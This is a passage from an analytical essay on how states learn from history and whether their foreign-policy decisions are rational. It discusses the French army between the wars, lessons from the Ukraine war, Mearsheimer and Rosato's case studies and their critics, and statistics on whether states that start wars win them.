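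Robert Jervis's explanation, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), is that people notice what happened more readily than why it happened, so they repeat a policy that worked in situations where the cause of its success is missing. They also learn too much from events they lived through, particularly early in adult life. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) similarly argues that people judge international politics by a formative experience and whatever recent event looks most like the problem at hand, which makes for "a very small historical sample".

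The size of the sample can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that neutrality protects a small state in 70 percent of great wars or in only 30 percent. After its own country is invaded, it should put the chance that the 70 percent figure is right at 30 percent. But if it also looks at nine other neutrals in a similar position and finds that six escaped, that chance rises to about 84 percent. Reiter makes the same point without numbers, noting that lessons from all small powers would be less biased than lessons from one's own experience. However, no two neutrals are in quite the same position. Bollt, in *Innocent Blood*, distinguishes eight factors that can draw a small neutral into a war or keep it out, and a country cannot separate their effects using only its own invasion.

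Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) shows how a historical comparison can shape a particular decision. In 1965 President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with events including Munich, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and, most often, the Korean War. Khong argues that analogies help leaders define a situation, judge the stakes, find possible responses and assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. The Korean comparison suggested that the United States could save South Vietnam by fighting, but it also reminded the advisers of China's intervention in 1950. This helps explain why Johnson escalated gradually instead of choosing the heavier bombing some of them preferred.

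George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected at the time that South Vietnam's situation differed from South Korea's. South Korea had a more stable government, and its enemy had openly invaded across the border, an act the United Nations condemned. Ball lost the argument, though nobody had hidden these differences from the president.

Leaders may also pick an analogy after they have made up their minds. War on the Rocks, a defense website, describes how advocates of counterinsurgency highlighted the British campaign in Malaya and then drew general lessons from the American troop surge in Iraq, which might have achieved little without a simultaneous Sunni revolt against al-Qaeda. Khong replies that Johnson's advisers also used analogies in private, where they had less need to sell a policy, and that the Korean comparison fits the option they chose. His argument is persuasive about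 Vietnam, although advisers also have to persuade one another in private.

*History, Learning, and International Relations*, published by E-International Relations, argues that a lesson's popularity has little to do with its accuracy. Lessons become popular when they are simple, call for action, flatter the nation or serve someone's political project. Inaccurate history can still occasionally help. John F. Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which claimed that Europe's leaders in 1914 had no idea how long and costly the war would be. Historians now think she was wrong, but the book may have made Kennedy more cautious during the Cuban missile crisis.

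### France between the wars

France learned from its defeat in 1871 and its victory in 1918, and suffered heavily for both lessons. After the Franco-Prussian War it copied much of Prussia's military organization, which served it well. But many French officers also blamed the defeat on passivity, and by 1913 official doctrine was to attack almost regardless of circumstances. Van Evera notes that the army punished or purged officers who criticized this doctrine. When the army put it into practice in August 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22 alone.

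France lost some 1.4 million soldiers in the war, and its generals came to the opposite conclusion, that firepower had made hasty attacks suicidal. They taught the "methodical battle", in which infantry, tanks and artillery advanced in stages under tight central control. A smaller force could hold the German border from the fortifications of the Maginot Line, begun around 1930, while the rest of the army met an invasion through Belgium.

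E-International Relations treats the Maginot Line as a bad lesson drawn from accurate history. Defenders had held a decisive advantage on the Western Front, but tanks, aircraft and new ways of combining them with infantry later gave fast attackers a chance. Murray and Sinnreich judge the French more harshly in *The Past as Prologue*. In their account, the Germans studied the last war with "brutal honesty", while the French reinterpreted their experience of its final years to fit what they already wanted. They reject the familiar explanation that the French prepared for the last war while the Germans looked ahead.

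The events of 1918 give some support to the harsher view. That spring, German troops broke through trench lines that had barely moved in years and advanced about 40 miles. A French officer could have taken this as evidence that movement was possible again. But the offensive also ran out of men and supplies, so an officer could have honestly concluded that breakthroughs don't last.

Domestic politics narrowed France's choices as well. In 1928 parliament cut compulsory service to one year. Elizabeth Kier argues that politicians on the left feared that a professional army would threaten the republic, while the generals thought one-year conscripts could do little except defend. Posen adds that France needed British help against a larger Germany and was more likely to get it if it didn't look like the aggressor. Given short-service soldiers, a smaller population and a reluctant ally, a defensive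 strategy was a reasonable choice, whatever the generals had learned from the war.

The army's treatment of dissent looks less reasonable. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, published a proposal for a professional armored force. The next year the high command declared itself the only authority on doctrine and required officers to get approval before publishing or lecturing on it. France built good tanks, at least as many as Germany had in 1940, and formed some modern mechanized divisions. But it spread many of its tanks among the infantry and formed its first heavy armored divisions only in January 1940.

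When Germany attacked in May 1940, the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, sent his best forces into Belgium and his main mobile reserve toward the Netherlands. The strongest German force came through the Ardennes forest and crossed the Meuse at Sedan. Gamelin had expected the main attack farther north, where Germany had planned to make it until early 1940. The historian Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* (2000) that the French lost mainly because they didn't question their assumption about where Germany would attack. But French doctrine also made the mistake harder to repair, because commanders at Sedan waited for orders and careful preparation before counterattacking, and by then German tanks were across the river.

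Sharman's conditions explain only part of this. France and Germany both went two decades without a major war to learn from, while weapons changed quickly, but the German army was more willing to examine itself. Under Hans von Seeckt, its chief in the early 1920s, several hundred officers worked on committees that studied what had gone wrong in the First World War. Defeat probably helped, because the Allies had cut the army to 100,000 men and the officers who remained had less of the old system to protect.

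Murray and Sinnreich agree that defeat can prompt change better than victory does, citing the American army after Vietnam, but they warn that French and Italian experience shows defeat does not guarantee change. Murray has described elsewhere how the German army criticized its own performance after beating Poland in 1939 and spent the winter retraining, so a winner can also learn if it looks for its faults. The French could study the same campaign, but they mostly concluded that France's situation was different from Poland's.

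Even the German review was honest only within limits. According to Murray and Sinnreich, Germany learned the tactical lessons of the First World War but not the strategic ones. No senior German military leader expressed qualms about Hitler's plan to invade the Soviet Union in 1941. Some began reading a memoir of Napoleon's Russian campaign only that December, when their armies were already stuck in the snow. An army can examine why an attack failed more easily than whether the country should have been at war, because the second question means criticizing the ruler. German nationalists had also spent the 1920s denying that the army had really lost.

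A change of leader can make such criticism possible without defeat in a world war. Janice Gross Stein's *Political learning by doing* argues that Mikhail Gorbachev rethought Soviet security through trial and error, learning from failure, and that neither the shift in world power nor the arrival of a younger generation is enough to explain what he did. Stein calls him an "uncommitted thinker", less attached to the old ideas than the men who had built their careers on them.

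### Learning from the war in Ukraine

The war that Russia began in 2022 has given armies the frequent feedback that France lacked. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Each side learned to jam the other's drones, often within weeks of a new model appearing. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones steered through fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, and Ukraine was soon making its own.

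Dara Massicot, who studies the Russian military, described in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025 how Russia had recovered from its poor start in the war. It built a system for collecting lessons at the front and passing them to factories, universities and training schools. This poses a problem for Van Evera's theory, because Russia jails critics of the war and still evaluates its weapons and tactics. Repression and evaluation may be easier to combine than he suggests, because a drone engineer can report a failing radio link without threatening anyone important, while an officer who calls the invasion a mistake threatens the president.

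Countries outside the war have also learned from it. In 2025 the United States unveiled a cheap attack drone modeled on the Iranian Shahed, which Russia had fired at Ukrainian cities in huge numbers. By December the United States had sent some of its new drones to the Middle East. The world's strongest military gains little prestige from imitating Iran, so it seems to have copied the Shahed because it works. In February 2025, NATO and Ukraine also opened a joint center in Poland to study the war's lessons.

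It is easier for armies to learn about drones than to change what their soldiers do. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 on an exercise held in Estonia the previous May, in which about ten Ukrainians played the enemy. In half a day they "destroyed" 17 armored vehicles, partly because NATO troops had left vehicles and tents in plain sight, even though their armies had been watching Ukraine for more than three years. But the exercise let the troops fail without the losses of a real battle, much as a trial in one city lets a firm fail on a small scale, and the soldiers involved have presumably hidden their tents since.

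Outsiders could also learn the wrong lessons from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Neither side controlled the air, and they fought mostly on land along a long, slow-moving front. A war over Taiwan would begin with a sea crossing, and a general who planned for it from Ukrainian experience alone would again be relying on a very small sample.

This fast learning did not help Russia decide whether to invade. The closest precedent was its seizure of Crimea in 2014, which met almost no armed resistance and brought fairly mild sanctions. If the Kremlin drew the obvious lesson from that success, it was learning in the way Jervis described.

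## Mearsheimer and Rosato's case studies of rational states

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato also open *How States Think* (2023) with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Gluck recalls that many observers, including Boris Johnson and US senator Mitt Romney, suggested that Vladimir Putin was being irrational. Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that his decision was rational, and that most states are rational most of the time. They believe their whole discipline depends on this. The Independent Institute quotes their warning that if nonrationality is the norm, state behavior can "neither be understood nor predicted". This is an exaggeration, since a government that always overrates its army is fairly easy to predict. But if they are right that most states are rational, conquest and learning seem too slow or unreliable to have made them so.

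### What makes a decision rational

A state has what the book calls goal rationality if it puts its own survival first, however it ranks its other goals, because a state that no longer exists can't pursue them. Aaron MacLean's *Realism meets reality* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) quotes the claim that this is a matter of "incontrovertible logic and evidence". East Germany is a small exception. Its freely elected parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany, presumably because members thought their voters would be better off without a separate state.

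Most of the book is about strategic rationality, which concerns the means states use to pursue their goals. To be rational in this sense, leaders must rely on a credible theory. Mearsheimer and Rosato define a theory as a simplified account of how some part of the world works. It is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its causal story is logically consistent and historical evidence supports it. It doesn't have to be true. Mearsheimer has argued for decades against democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies don't fight each other, but he and Rosato still count it as credible.

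The other credible theories, according to MacLean, include several versions of realism, liberal theories about how trade and international institutions promote peace, and constructivist theories, which emphasize ideas and identities as Wendt does. The book rejects racial theories, the theory that civilizations are bound to clash, and the domino theory, which holds that when one country changes its political system, its neighbors will follow. Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy* gives some of the reasons for rejecting the last two. During the Counter-Reformation, Catholic states sided with Protestant ones against any state that was growing too strong. Communism didn't sweep through Asia after the United States lost in Vietnam, although Laos and Cambodia did become communist. Mearsheimer and Rosato also reject some theories that other academics still defend, such as the theory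 that democratic leaders can make threats believable because voters punish leaders who back down.

The state as a whole must also deliberate, which means that key officials debate freely and someone with the authority to do so then decides. Gluck describes three ways this can happen. Officials may agree on a theory and a policy from the start and have little to debate, they may begin divided and persuade one another, or they may stay divided until the leader decides. The process fails if officials silence, coerce or lie to one another, or withhold information.

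Many scholars define a rational choice differently, as the one with the highest expected utility. A government would assign a probability and a value to each possible outcome of each policy, then pick the policy with the best average. Mearsheimer and Rosato think this works where reliable data are plentiful, as in some economic decisions, but that governments deciding on war know far too little. In a hypothetical case, a government values victory at 10, defeat at −20 and peace at 0, so fighting makes sense only if its chance of winning is above two in three. If its generals can say only that the chance is between 50 and 80 percent, the expected value of war is between −5 and 4, and the calculation can't show whether war is better than peace. Mearsheimer and Rosato say that leaders in this position turn to theory. They add that expected utility doesn't describe how anyone thinks.

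Gluck doubts that Mearsheimer and Rosato offer a real alternative. He points out that the United States prepares for terrorist attacks rather than a British landing in Massachusetts because the attacks are much more likely. In the invented case, a theory can help the government decide only by changing its view of the likely outcomes or of how much they matter. If rivals usually grow more dangerous with time, for example, peace is worth less than 0. Theories therefore seem to supply estimates for the calculation rather than replace it. The main remaining difference is that Mearsheimer and Rosato don't ask leaders to make those estimates precise or consistent with one another.

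### Ten rational decisions and four irrational ones

Mearsheimer and Rosato tested their claim on ten decisions that scholars often call irrational. Five concern grand strategy, a state's overall plan for its security. They judged Germany's strategy toward Britain, France and Russia before 1914 rational because its leaders reasoned about the balance of power and consulted one another. They judged Japan's strategy toward the Soviet Union before the Second World War rational for the same reason. They also judged France's strategy rational because its leaders agreed, after the Munich crisis of 1938, to deter Germany and seek an alliance with the Soviet Union, as realists would advise.

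The other two grand strategies are American. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* describes NATO expansion as a contest between realists, who expected it to alarm Russia, and liberals, who expected it to spread democracy and peace. President Clinton sided with the liberals after an open debate. Mearsheimer and Rosato also count liberal hegemony, the wider American policy of spreading democracy, open markets and international institutions after the Cold War, as rational because it too rested on credible liberal theories. Mearsheimer is a prominent critic of both policies, so he and Rosato are at least not simply calling decisions rational because they like them.

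The remaining five cases are decisions made in crises. Germany went to war in 1914 to stop its rivals from overtaking it. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after its leaders concluded, in long discussions, that an American oil embargo would otherwise cripple the country. In the book's account, Germany invaded the Soviet Union the same year mainly to remove a rival great power. President Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis after days of argument among his advisers. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 after its leaders weighed the danger of losing control of their allies.

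Four decisions fail the test, because leaders relied on a theory that wasn't credible, or on none, and didn't properly deliberate. Before the First World War, Admiral Tirpitz planned a German fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it, and he silenced officers who questioned his strategy. In the 1930s, Britain decided not to prepare an army to fight on the continent. According to the book, as quoted in Law & Liberty, Neville Chamberlain's preference for this policy had "no apparent theoretical foundation" and came largely from his horror of another world war. In *Thinking Like a State* (2023), their *Foreign Affairs* exchange with the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that Britain appeased Hitler at Munich because this earlier decision had left its army unfit to fight him. The other two decisions are the American-backed landing of Cuban exiles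 at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In both cases, a small group of officials took control of the decision.

Mearsheimer and Rosato found only one case of irrational goals, the Third Reich's refusal to surrender when defeat was certain. MacLean thinks they misunderstand it. Hitler's regime existed to dominate peoples it considered inferior, so a Germany that lived quietly among them would no longer have been a Nazi state. Surrender would have saved Germany but ended the regime, and the book's rule that survival comes first doesn't distinguish between the survival of the country and that of its regime.

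### Germany in 1914 and Iraq in 2003

The German case shows how a decision qualifies as rational. As Law & Liberty summarizes it, German leaders saw France enlarging its army and Russia rebuilding after its defeat by Japan in 1905. They reasoned that Germany should strike the well-organized French first, turn on Russia before it recovered, and deal with Britain once the continent was secure. This reasoning counts as a credible theory because several kinds of realism hold that a state may fight to keep a rival from becoming stronger. As evidence of deliberation, Mearsheimer and Rosato cite memoranda that the high command exchanged and revised with other departments. They also quote General Franz von Wandel of the War Ministry, who noted that people were "generally resolved for such a proposition".

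The memoranda are good evidence that the army planned carefully, but weaker evidence about how Germany's leaders made decisions in July 1914. On July 5, a week after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Kaiser promised Austria-Hungary his support before consulting his chancellor. He met the chancellor and a few officers that afternoon, while Moltke, chief of the general staff, was away at a spa. On August 1, the Kaiser briefly hoped that France would stay out of the war and wanted to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke told him this was impossible because the army had stopped updating its eastern war plan in 1913.

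*How States Think* counts Germany's decision for war in 1914 as rational, mostly because its test doesn't require anyone to have argued the other side. Germany's civilian and military leaders had been thinking about a European war for years, and by July most of them accepted the risk. Under the book's rules, that agreement is enough. But a government that had really debated its options would probably have kept more than one war plan ready.

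The Bush administration fails both of Mearsheimer and Rosato's tests of rationality. They argue that two of the main theories behind the Iraq war had been discredited before 2003. One was that the United States could create democracies by force, which had worked in only 3 percent of American attempts since the Second World War, according to the figure Law & Liberty reports. The other was the domino theory, applied to the spread of democracy through the Middle East. They also say that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld refused to discuss seriously what would happen after Baghdad fell, and pressured intelligence agencies to support their views. General Keith Kellogg later recalled that "there was no real plan".

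Yarhi-Milo thinks the Bush administration met both requirements. Its theory was that it had to act before Iraq acquired nuclear weapons, and Rumsfeld argued with the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, about whether to invade and with how many troops. She has a point about the theory, because the book considers it rational for Germany to have tried to stop a rival from gaining strength. Iraq was hardly a rising great power in 2003, but that is an objection to how the administration applied the theory, not to the theory itself. The administration believed in both preventive war and spreading democracy, so whether the invasion counts as rational depends on which of them a historian treats as the real reason for it.

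Mearsheimer and Rosato have the stronger argument about deliberation. Debating troop numbers did not replace discussing how to govern Iraq, and military planners who foresaw trouble after the fighting didn't press the point. But Roberts (2023), a historian who reviewed the book mostly favorably, considers tactics like Cheney's and Rumsfeld's quite normal when officials disagree. If he is right, a close look at other decisions should reveal many more failures of deliberation.

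### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

Mearsheimer and Rosato apply the same test to Russia in the book's preface. In their view, Russia's leaders saw Ukraine's growing ties with NATO as a threat and went to war to keep the balance of power from shifting against them. Gluck reports that they cite the speech Putin gave as the invasion began and a *Washington Post* column predicting that Russia would quickly win the first stage of a war.

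They also claim that Russian leaders deliberated. In 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Ukrainian membership in NATO was "the brightest of all redlines for the Russian elite (not just Putin)". According to The Misesian, they also cite the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, who was asked whether Putin had consulted his advisers and replied that Russia's decision-making mechanism "was fully employed".

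Burns's message is good evidence that Russian officials shared a theory about NATO, but it can't show that they discussed an invasion fourteen years later. People who agree that Ukraine must stay out of NATO can still disagree about whether to attack Ukraine. Lavrov had an obvious reason to answer as he did, and the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Gluck adds that many other senior officials knew nothing of the plan in the preceding weeks.

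Yarhi-Milo points to the meeting of Russia's Security Council that Putin televised three days before the invasion, formally to decide whether to recognize two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. Every member agreed with him, and when Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. She also wrote that Putin had removed dissenting ministers and officers. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that not one minister or top general lost his job. Even if they are right, Putin may have had few dissenters to remove because he consulted hardly anyone.

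At least one adviser may have offered an alternative. Reuters reported in September 2022 that Dmitry Kozak, Putin's envoy on Ukraine, had reached a provisional deal that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied the story. If true, it slightly supports Mearsheimer and Rosato's case by showing that an adviser spoke up. But it weakens their account of Putin's motive, unless he didn't trust Ukraine to keep the deal. Gluck thinks they neglect another motive, Putin's publicly stated hostility to a separate Ukrainian identity.

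The test also gives little weight to facts. Putin seems to have expected Ukraine's government to collapse quickly, as many foreign analysts did. That was a belief about one country, not a theory of international politics, and his intelligence services' job was to check it. A leader can have a respectable theory of why Ukraine matters and still have poor grounds for thinking he can conquer it. Instrumental rationality requires reasonable beliefs about both. Russia may well have had a credible theory in 2022, but the public evidence doesn't establish that its leaders deliberated.

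### How much the cases prove

Olejarz (2024), in *Racjonalność w stosunkach międzynarodowych*, praised the book's "meticulous investigation", and *How States Think* (2025), a review on a British libertarian website, welcomed the book's challenge to the habit of treating foreign leaders as lunatics. Roberts found the cases "quite convincing" on the whole. Even MacLean, who rejects most of the argument, agrees that liberals are too quick to see dictators' decisions as irrational errors.

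*Critical Review* devoted a special issue to the book in 2024. In that issue, Kertzer (2024) argued in *How Political Psychologists Think* that Mearsheimer and Rosato misdescribe his field. He said that psychologists often revise particular assumptions about how people choose, and that Mearsheimer and Rosato mistake this for a rejection of rationality in general. He also thought the book's claims went beyond its evidence. Mearsheimer and Rosato defended their definition and their cases in *Homo Theoreticus* (2024). Beatrice Heuser continued the argument in *Flawed Strategy* (2025), urging readers to stop treating leaders as rational actors and states as single players.

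Mearsheimer and Rosato chose decisions with a bad reputation to make the test hard, reasoning that if even these were rational, more ordinary decisions surely would be too. Ten cases could be enough to support a claim about "most" decisions. If ten drawn at random were all rational, we could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 26 percent of all decisions are irrational. But these ten weren't drawn at random, and they may not be especially hard cases either. The six made by Germany, Japan and France all preceded a catastrophic defeat, which surely contributed to their reputation, and by the book's own standard a bad outcome isn't evidence of a bad process. Decisions about world wars also tend to get more meetings than routine ones, which may make them easier cases.

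The case studies often give little evidence of real debate. MacLean's example is the American decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, one of the book's shorter cases. Irving Janis had attributed the decision to groupthink, meaning that officials suppressed their doubts to preserve agreement. According to MacLean, Mearsheimer and Rosato answer Janis in one paragraph, where they say that leaders met often and showed no sign of pressuring one another, but don't mention General MacArthur. Gluck finds the same problem in their account of France after Munich, which doesn't rule out that the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, strong-armed his opponents. He also notes that they report President Johnson's meeting with a group of advisers on Vietnam but give almost no detail about what was discussed.

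Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that they examined a large secondary literature that reflects the primary documents, and that Yarhi-Milo names no evidence they missed. That is a fair reply to her complaint about archives, but she also argues that their test can't distinguish real deliberation from staged deliberation. Suppose half of all decisions involve real debate, and that 90 percent of those decisions and 60 percent of the rest leave records that look like debate. Then three quarters of all decisions will look deliberative, and 40 percent of those will have involved no real debate.

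Germany's decision to invade the Soviet Union could mislead a historian in this way. MacLean notes that the book quotes several generals who sound like realists and treats Nazi ideology as secondary. The generals may have sounded like realists because they shared a credible theory, or because they didn't want to contradict Hitler. Roberts accepts that strategy may have prompted the invasion, but argues that Hitler's worldview led him to see war as the way to remove the Soviet threat. Roberts sees the opposite problem in Stalin, who received briefings and outside views but deliberated mainly in his own head. Roberts doubts that this made Stalin's foreign policy less rational than that of Leonid Brezhnev, who consulted his colleagues.

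The evidence is better for the United States. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied 2,685 foreign policy discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after the researchers accounted for his own views. This supports Mearsheimer and Rosato because it suggests that presidents listened to their advisers. It gives less reason to trust the decisions themselves, since a president could get different advice on the same problem by inviting different people. Yarhi-Milo adds that deliberation can strengthen a bias that all the participants share.

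Another objection is that some credible theory can support almost any policy. The University of Navarra review points out that invading Ukraine and not invading might have been equally rational for Putin. Mearsheimer's standard used to be stricter. Quillette (2023) notes that he once called Germany "foolish" for not attacking France in 1905, while Russia was weak from its war with Japan. Under the new standard, a defensive realist in Berlin would have had a credible reason to wait, so both restraint in 1905 and war in 1914 could be rational.

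MacLean also finds the argument somewhat circular, because scholars of international relations drew up the list of rational theories, and the list consists largely of their own. The test does exclude some cases, since four decisions failed it. But its standard for theories is low, so whether a decision passes depends mostly on the deliberation behind it, which is much harder to observe.

### Whether danger makes states rational

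The book partly attributes states' rationality to competition. The University of Navarra quotes its claim that because international politics is "a dangerous business", states are "powerfully inclined to rely on credible theories" and to deliberate. Leaders think hard because they know that failure can have severe consequences. Mearsheimer (2024) similarly writes that the horror of war makes international politics "such a deadly serious business".

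This argument relies on incentives rather than selection, so it doesn't require any state to be conquered or to copy another. Engelsberg Ideas' *Have Realists lost their way?* describes realists in Waltz's tradition as believing that states are free to do "damn fool" things but will suffer for it. Mearsheimer and Rosato think leaders usually foresee the punishment and avoid such behavior. Mearsheimer complained in 2009 that Waltz's theory explained too little without the assumption that states are rational, and he and Rosato try to show in their book that states are rational.

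If Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, competition has less scope to select for rationality. Selection requires lasting differences between competitors, and a state gains little advantage from deliberating if nearly all its rivals do so too. Success would then depend on something else, such as size or the luck of having picked the credible theory that happened to be true.

If danger makes governments careful, they should decide most carefully when they are most threatened. The book's cases give mixed support for this. The Bay of Pigs and Iraq fit, because the United States was attacking much weaker countries that couldn't threaten its existence. Britain in the 1930s and the Third Reich in 1945 don't fit, because Britain faced Nazi Germany and the Third Reich faced destruction. Nor do NATO expansion and liberal hegemony, which the book counts as rational although the United States has rarely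 been safer than it was in the 1990s. A better test would follow the same governments through safe and dangerous periods, with the quality of debate rated by people who didn't know which periods were dangerous.

Danger can't teach a state a credible theory either, just as the wish for profit didn't teach Indian mill owners to record defects. According to MacLean, the book's explanation is that future policymakers absorb academic theories before they take office. If so, universities deserve some of the credit that the book gives to danger. But Mearsheimer didn't publish his book on offensive realism until 2001, so the Kaiser's generals must have been using older ideas about power that realists later turned into theories. A historian has to judge whether those ideas resemble the later theory closely enough to count.

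### Coherence from one decision to the next

Mearsheimer and Rosato judge each decision separately, and their definition of rationality doesn't require a state's decisions to be consistent with one another. In a hypothetical case, a president who follows a liberal theory spends $20 billion on military bases in a distant democracy. The next president, a realist who fears this ally will drag the country into a war, spends $5 billion to close them. A third president, another liberal, spends $20 billion to reopen them. All three decisions count as rational, because each president puts survival first, relies on a theory from the book's list and lets advisers argue freely. Yet the country has spent $45 billion on bases it could have had for $20 billion.

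Changing course can be coherent. If the second president had learned that the ally was planning a war, closing the bases would have been a sensible response to new information. But by the book's standard, the president needs no such reason, because all credible theories count equally and each government may choose among them.

The definition provides some coherence within a single decision. When three ministers vote on three policies, each policy can lose to another by majority vote, but a leader with the final say can end the cycle by choosing one. Putting survival first also rules out some reversals, but only when survival is at stake, which is seldom the case for a great power.

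A single government can pass Mearsheimer and Rosato's test of rationality with every policy and still work against itself. MacLean notes that they expect policymakers to mix theories, since no theory suits every problem. A government could therefore enlarge an alliance on the liberal theory that a neighbor will come to see the alliance as harmless, and in the same year deploy missiles on the realist theory that the neighbor is a future enemy. Each policy might be reasonable alone, but the missiles would give the neighbor a good reason to fear the alliance.

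## What happens to states after costly blunders

Waltz's theory allows for governments that decide badly, provided they suffer for it. Mearsheimer quotes Waltz's remarks that dominant powers have often "behaved badly" and "lead troubled lives". Trouble will change a state's conduct only if it is severe enough and affects people who can change the policy.

### How often starting a war succeeds

Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Initiators won 73 percent of the wars up to 1900, but only 43 percent of those afterward. In the 23 wars after 1945, initiators won 33 percent and lost 39 percent, and the rest had no clear winner. The post-1945 figures are rough because there were so few wars, but the fall from 73 to 33 percent is too large to be due to chance.

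It is often hard to say who started a war. Lindley and Schildkraut usually count the state that wanted to change the existing situation as the initiator. One of their databases counts whichever state took the first military action, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Another counts the side that first attacked in strength. These two databases list different initiators in 22 of the 79 wars, and they also differ on who won. Initiators won between 36 and 53 percent of the wars after 1900, depending on which lists of initiators and winners are combined, but their win rate declined under every combination.

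Other studies found that initiators won more often. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that they won 42 of 58 wars between 1815 and 1974, or 72 percent, and took this as evidence that states go to war on purpose and not by accident. Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray studied only great power wars, starting in 1495, and found that initiators won 56, 52, 53, 74 and 67 percent of them in five successive centuries. Their figure for the twentieth century is much higher than Lindley and Schildkraut's, probably because Wang and Ray left out wars among smaller states.

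A state that starts a war can also win the fighting without getting what it fought for. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) reports that attackers have won on the battlefield in roughly half of the wars they have started since 1648, but achieved their political aims in only about one in four. He thinks war has become less worthwhile because an invader once had to defeat only an army, but now has to subdue a whole people, often one that outsiders are arming.

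Lebow studied 88 uses of force since 1945, including interventions that governments avoided calling wars, and found miscalculation in nearly three quarters of them. He argues that leaders usually had the information they needed and ignored it. But he knew how the cases had turned out when he coded them, and a mistaken estimate is much easier to spot after a defeat.

### Why a lost war may have been a reasonable bet

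Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in 1973, and many historians think he knew he couldn't win militarily. He hoped a war would create enough international pressure to recover land Egypt had lost in 1967. Egypt did worse in the fighting but got the Sinai peninsula back under the 1979 peace treaty. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would still have preferred to win, which is surely true, but that preference doesn't make the war an unreasonable risk.

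A government may also fight because peace looks worse. Suppose it expects to lose a province worth 6 if it does nothing. If it fights, it has a 30 percent chance of losing nothing and a 70 percent chance of being defeated and losing 8. Its expected loss from war is 5.6, so it should fight even though it will probably be defeated.

Lindley and Schildkraut point out that bad luck can't explain a steady decline in attackers' success rate, since there is no reason for luck to favor defenders more now than in 1850. But the rate leaves out demands that succeed without a war, so it can fall even when governments' judgment hasn't changed. In a hypothetical case, ten governments make demands, six on much weaker neighbors and four on equals. If every neighbor fights, and the attackers beat all the weak ones and half of the equals, they win eight wars out of ten. If the weak neighbors give in at once,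 only four wars happen and the attackers win two, so their success rate falls from 80 to 50 percent.

Lindley and Schildkraut also conclude that states are not learning, because they keep starting wars about as often as before. Their data include 24 wars from 1901 to 1945 and 23 from 1946 to 1991. But there were roughly twice as many states in the later period, so the average state started wars about half as often. Some of the new states were too weak to attack anyone, which accounts for part of the drop.

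### Who paid for the largest blunders

Germany lost about two million soldiers in the First World War, and its defeat in 1918 led to the loss of an eighth of its territory and the end of its monarchy. These losses were severe, but they kept Germany from trying to dominate Europe again for only about twenty years.

Defeat in 1945 had much harsher consequences for Germany. Hitler killed himself, and the Allies hanged ten other leading Nazis at Nuremberg. About five million German soldiers had died. Germany lost a quarter of its prewar territory, some twelve million Germans fled or were driven from their homes farther east, and the country remained divided until 1990. West Germany was rich again within twenty years, but it didn't try to recover the lost land by force.

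Japan lost its empire and about three million people, and its American occupiers drafted a constitution that renounced war. The Allies hanged seven Japanese leaders, including the wartime prime minister Hideki Tojo, but Emperor Hirohito reigned until 1989. Nobusuke Kishi, who had been in Tojo's cabinet when it declared war on the United States, became prime minister in 1957.

Germany and Japan both gave up conquest after 1945, but Germany's return to conquest after its defeat in 1918 suggests that their losses alone would not have been enough. Foreign officials also governed both countries for years and rewrote their institutions, and the United States then protected them, so neither needed to compete for power on its own.

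The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without being invaded. Historians disagree about how much foreign policy contributed, but military spending and a nine-year war in Afghanistan added to the strain of a failing economy and of independence movements in the republics. The four senior officials who had pushed through the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 (Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov, Dmitry Ustinov and Andrei Gromyko) had all died by the end of 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew the troops, lost his office when the union dissolved.

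The Soviet communist regime ended, and Moscow lost about a quarter of its territory and half its population. The life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Russia kept the nuclear weapons and the seat on the United Nations Security Council. Since no other state took control of its foreign policy, this was not a state death under the usual definition. Communism stopped guiding Moscow's foreign policy, but Moscow continued to use force against its neighbors, in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine from 2014.

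The United States lost nearly 4,500 troops in Iraq and spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. American voters reelected George W. Bush in 2004, then turned against his party in the congressional elections of 2006, after which Donald Rumsfeld resigned as defense secretary. The country lost no territory and remained the world's strongest military power. For a while, presidents were warier of sending large armies abroad, but American forces have since bombed Libya and Iran. Lebow counts the United States as the most frequent initiator since 1945, followed by Russia.

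Argentina's defeat in the Falklands in 1982 was a small loss for the country but a serious one for its rulers. About 650 Argentines died. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the dictator who had ordered the invasion, lost power within days of the surrender, and an elected government replaced the military regime the next year. Argentina still claims the islands but hasn't tried to seize them again. A state may change its policy more after a small loss that hurts the people who made the decision than after a huge one that hurts everybody else.

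### Errors of inaction

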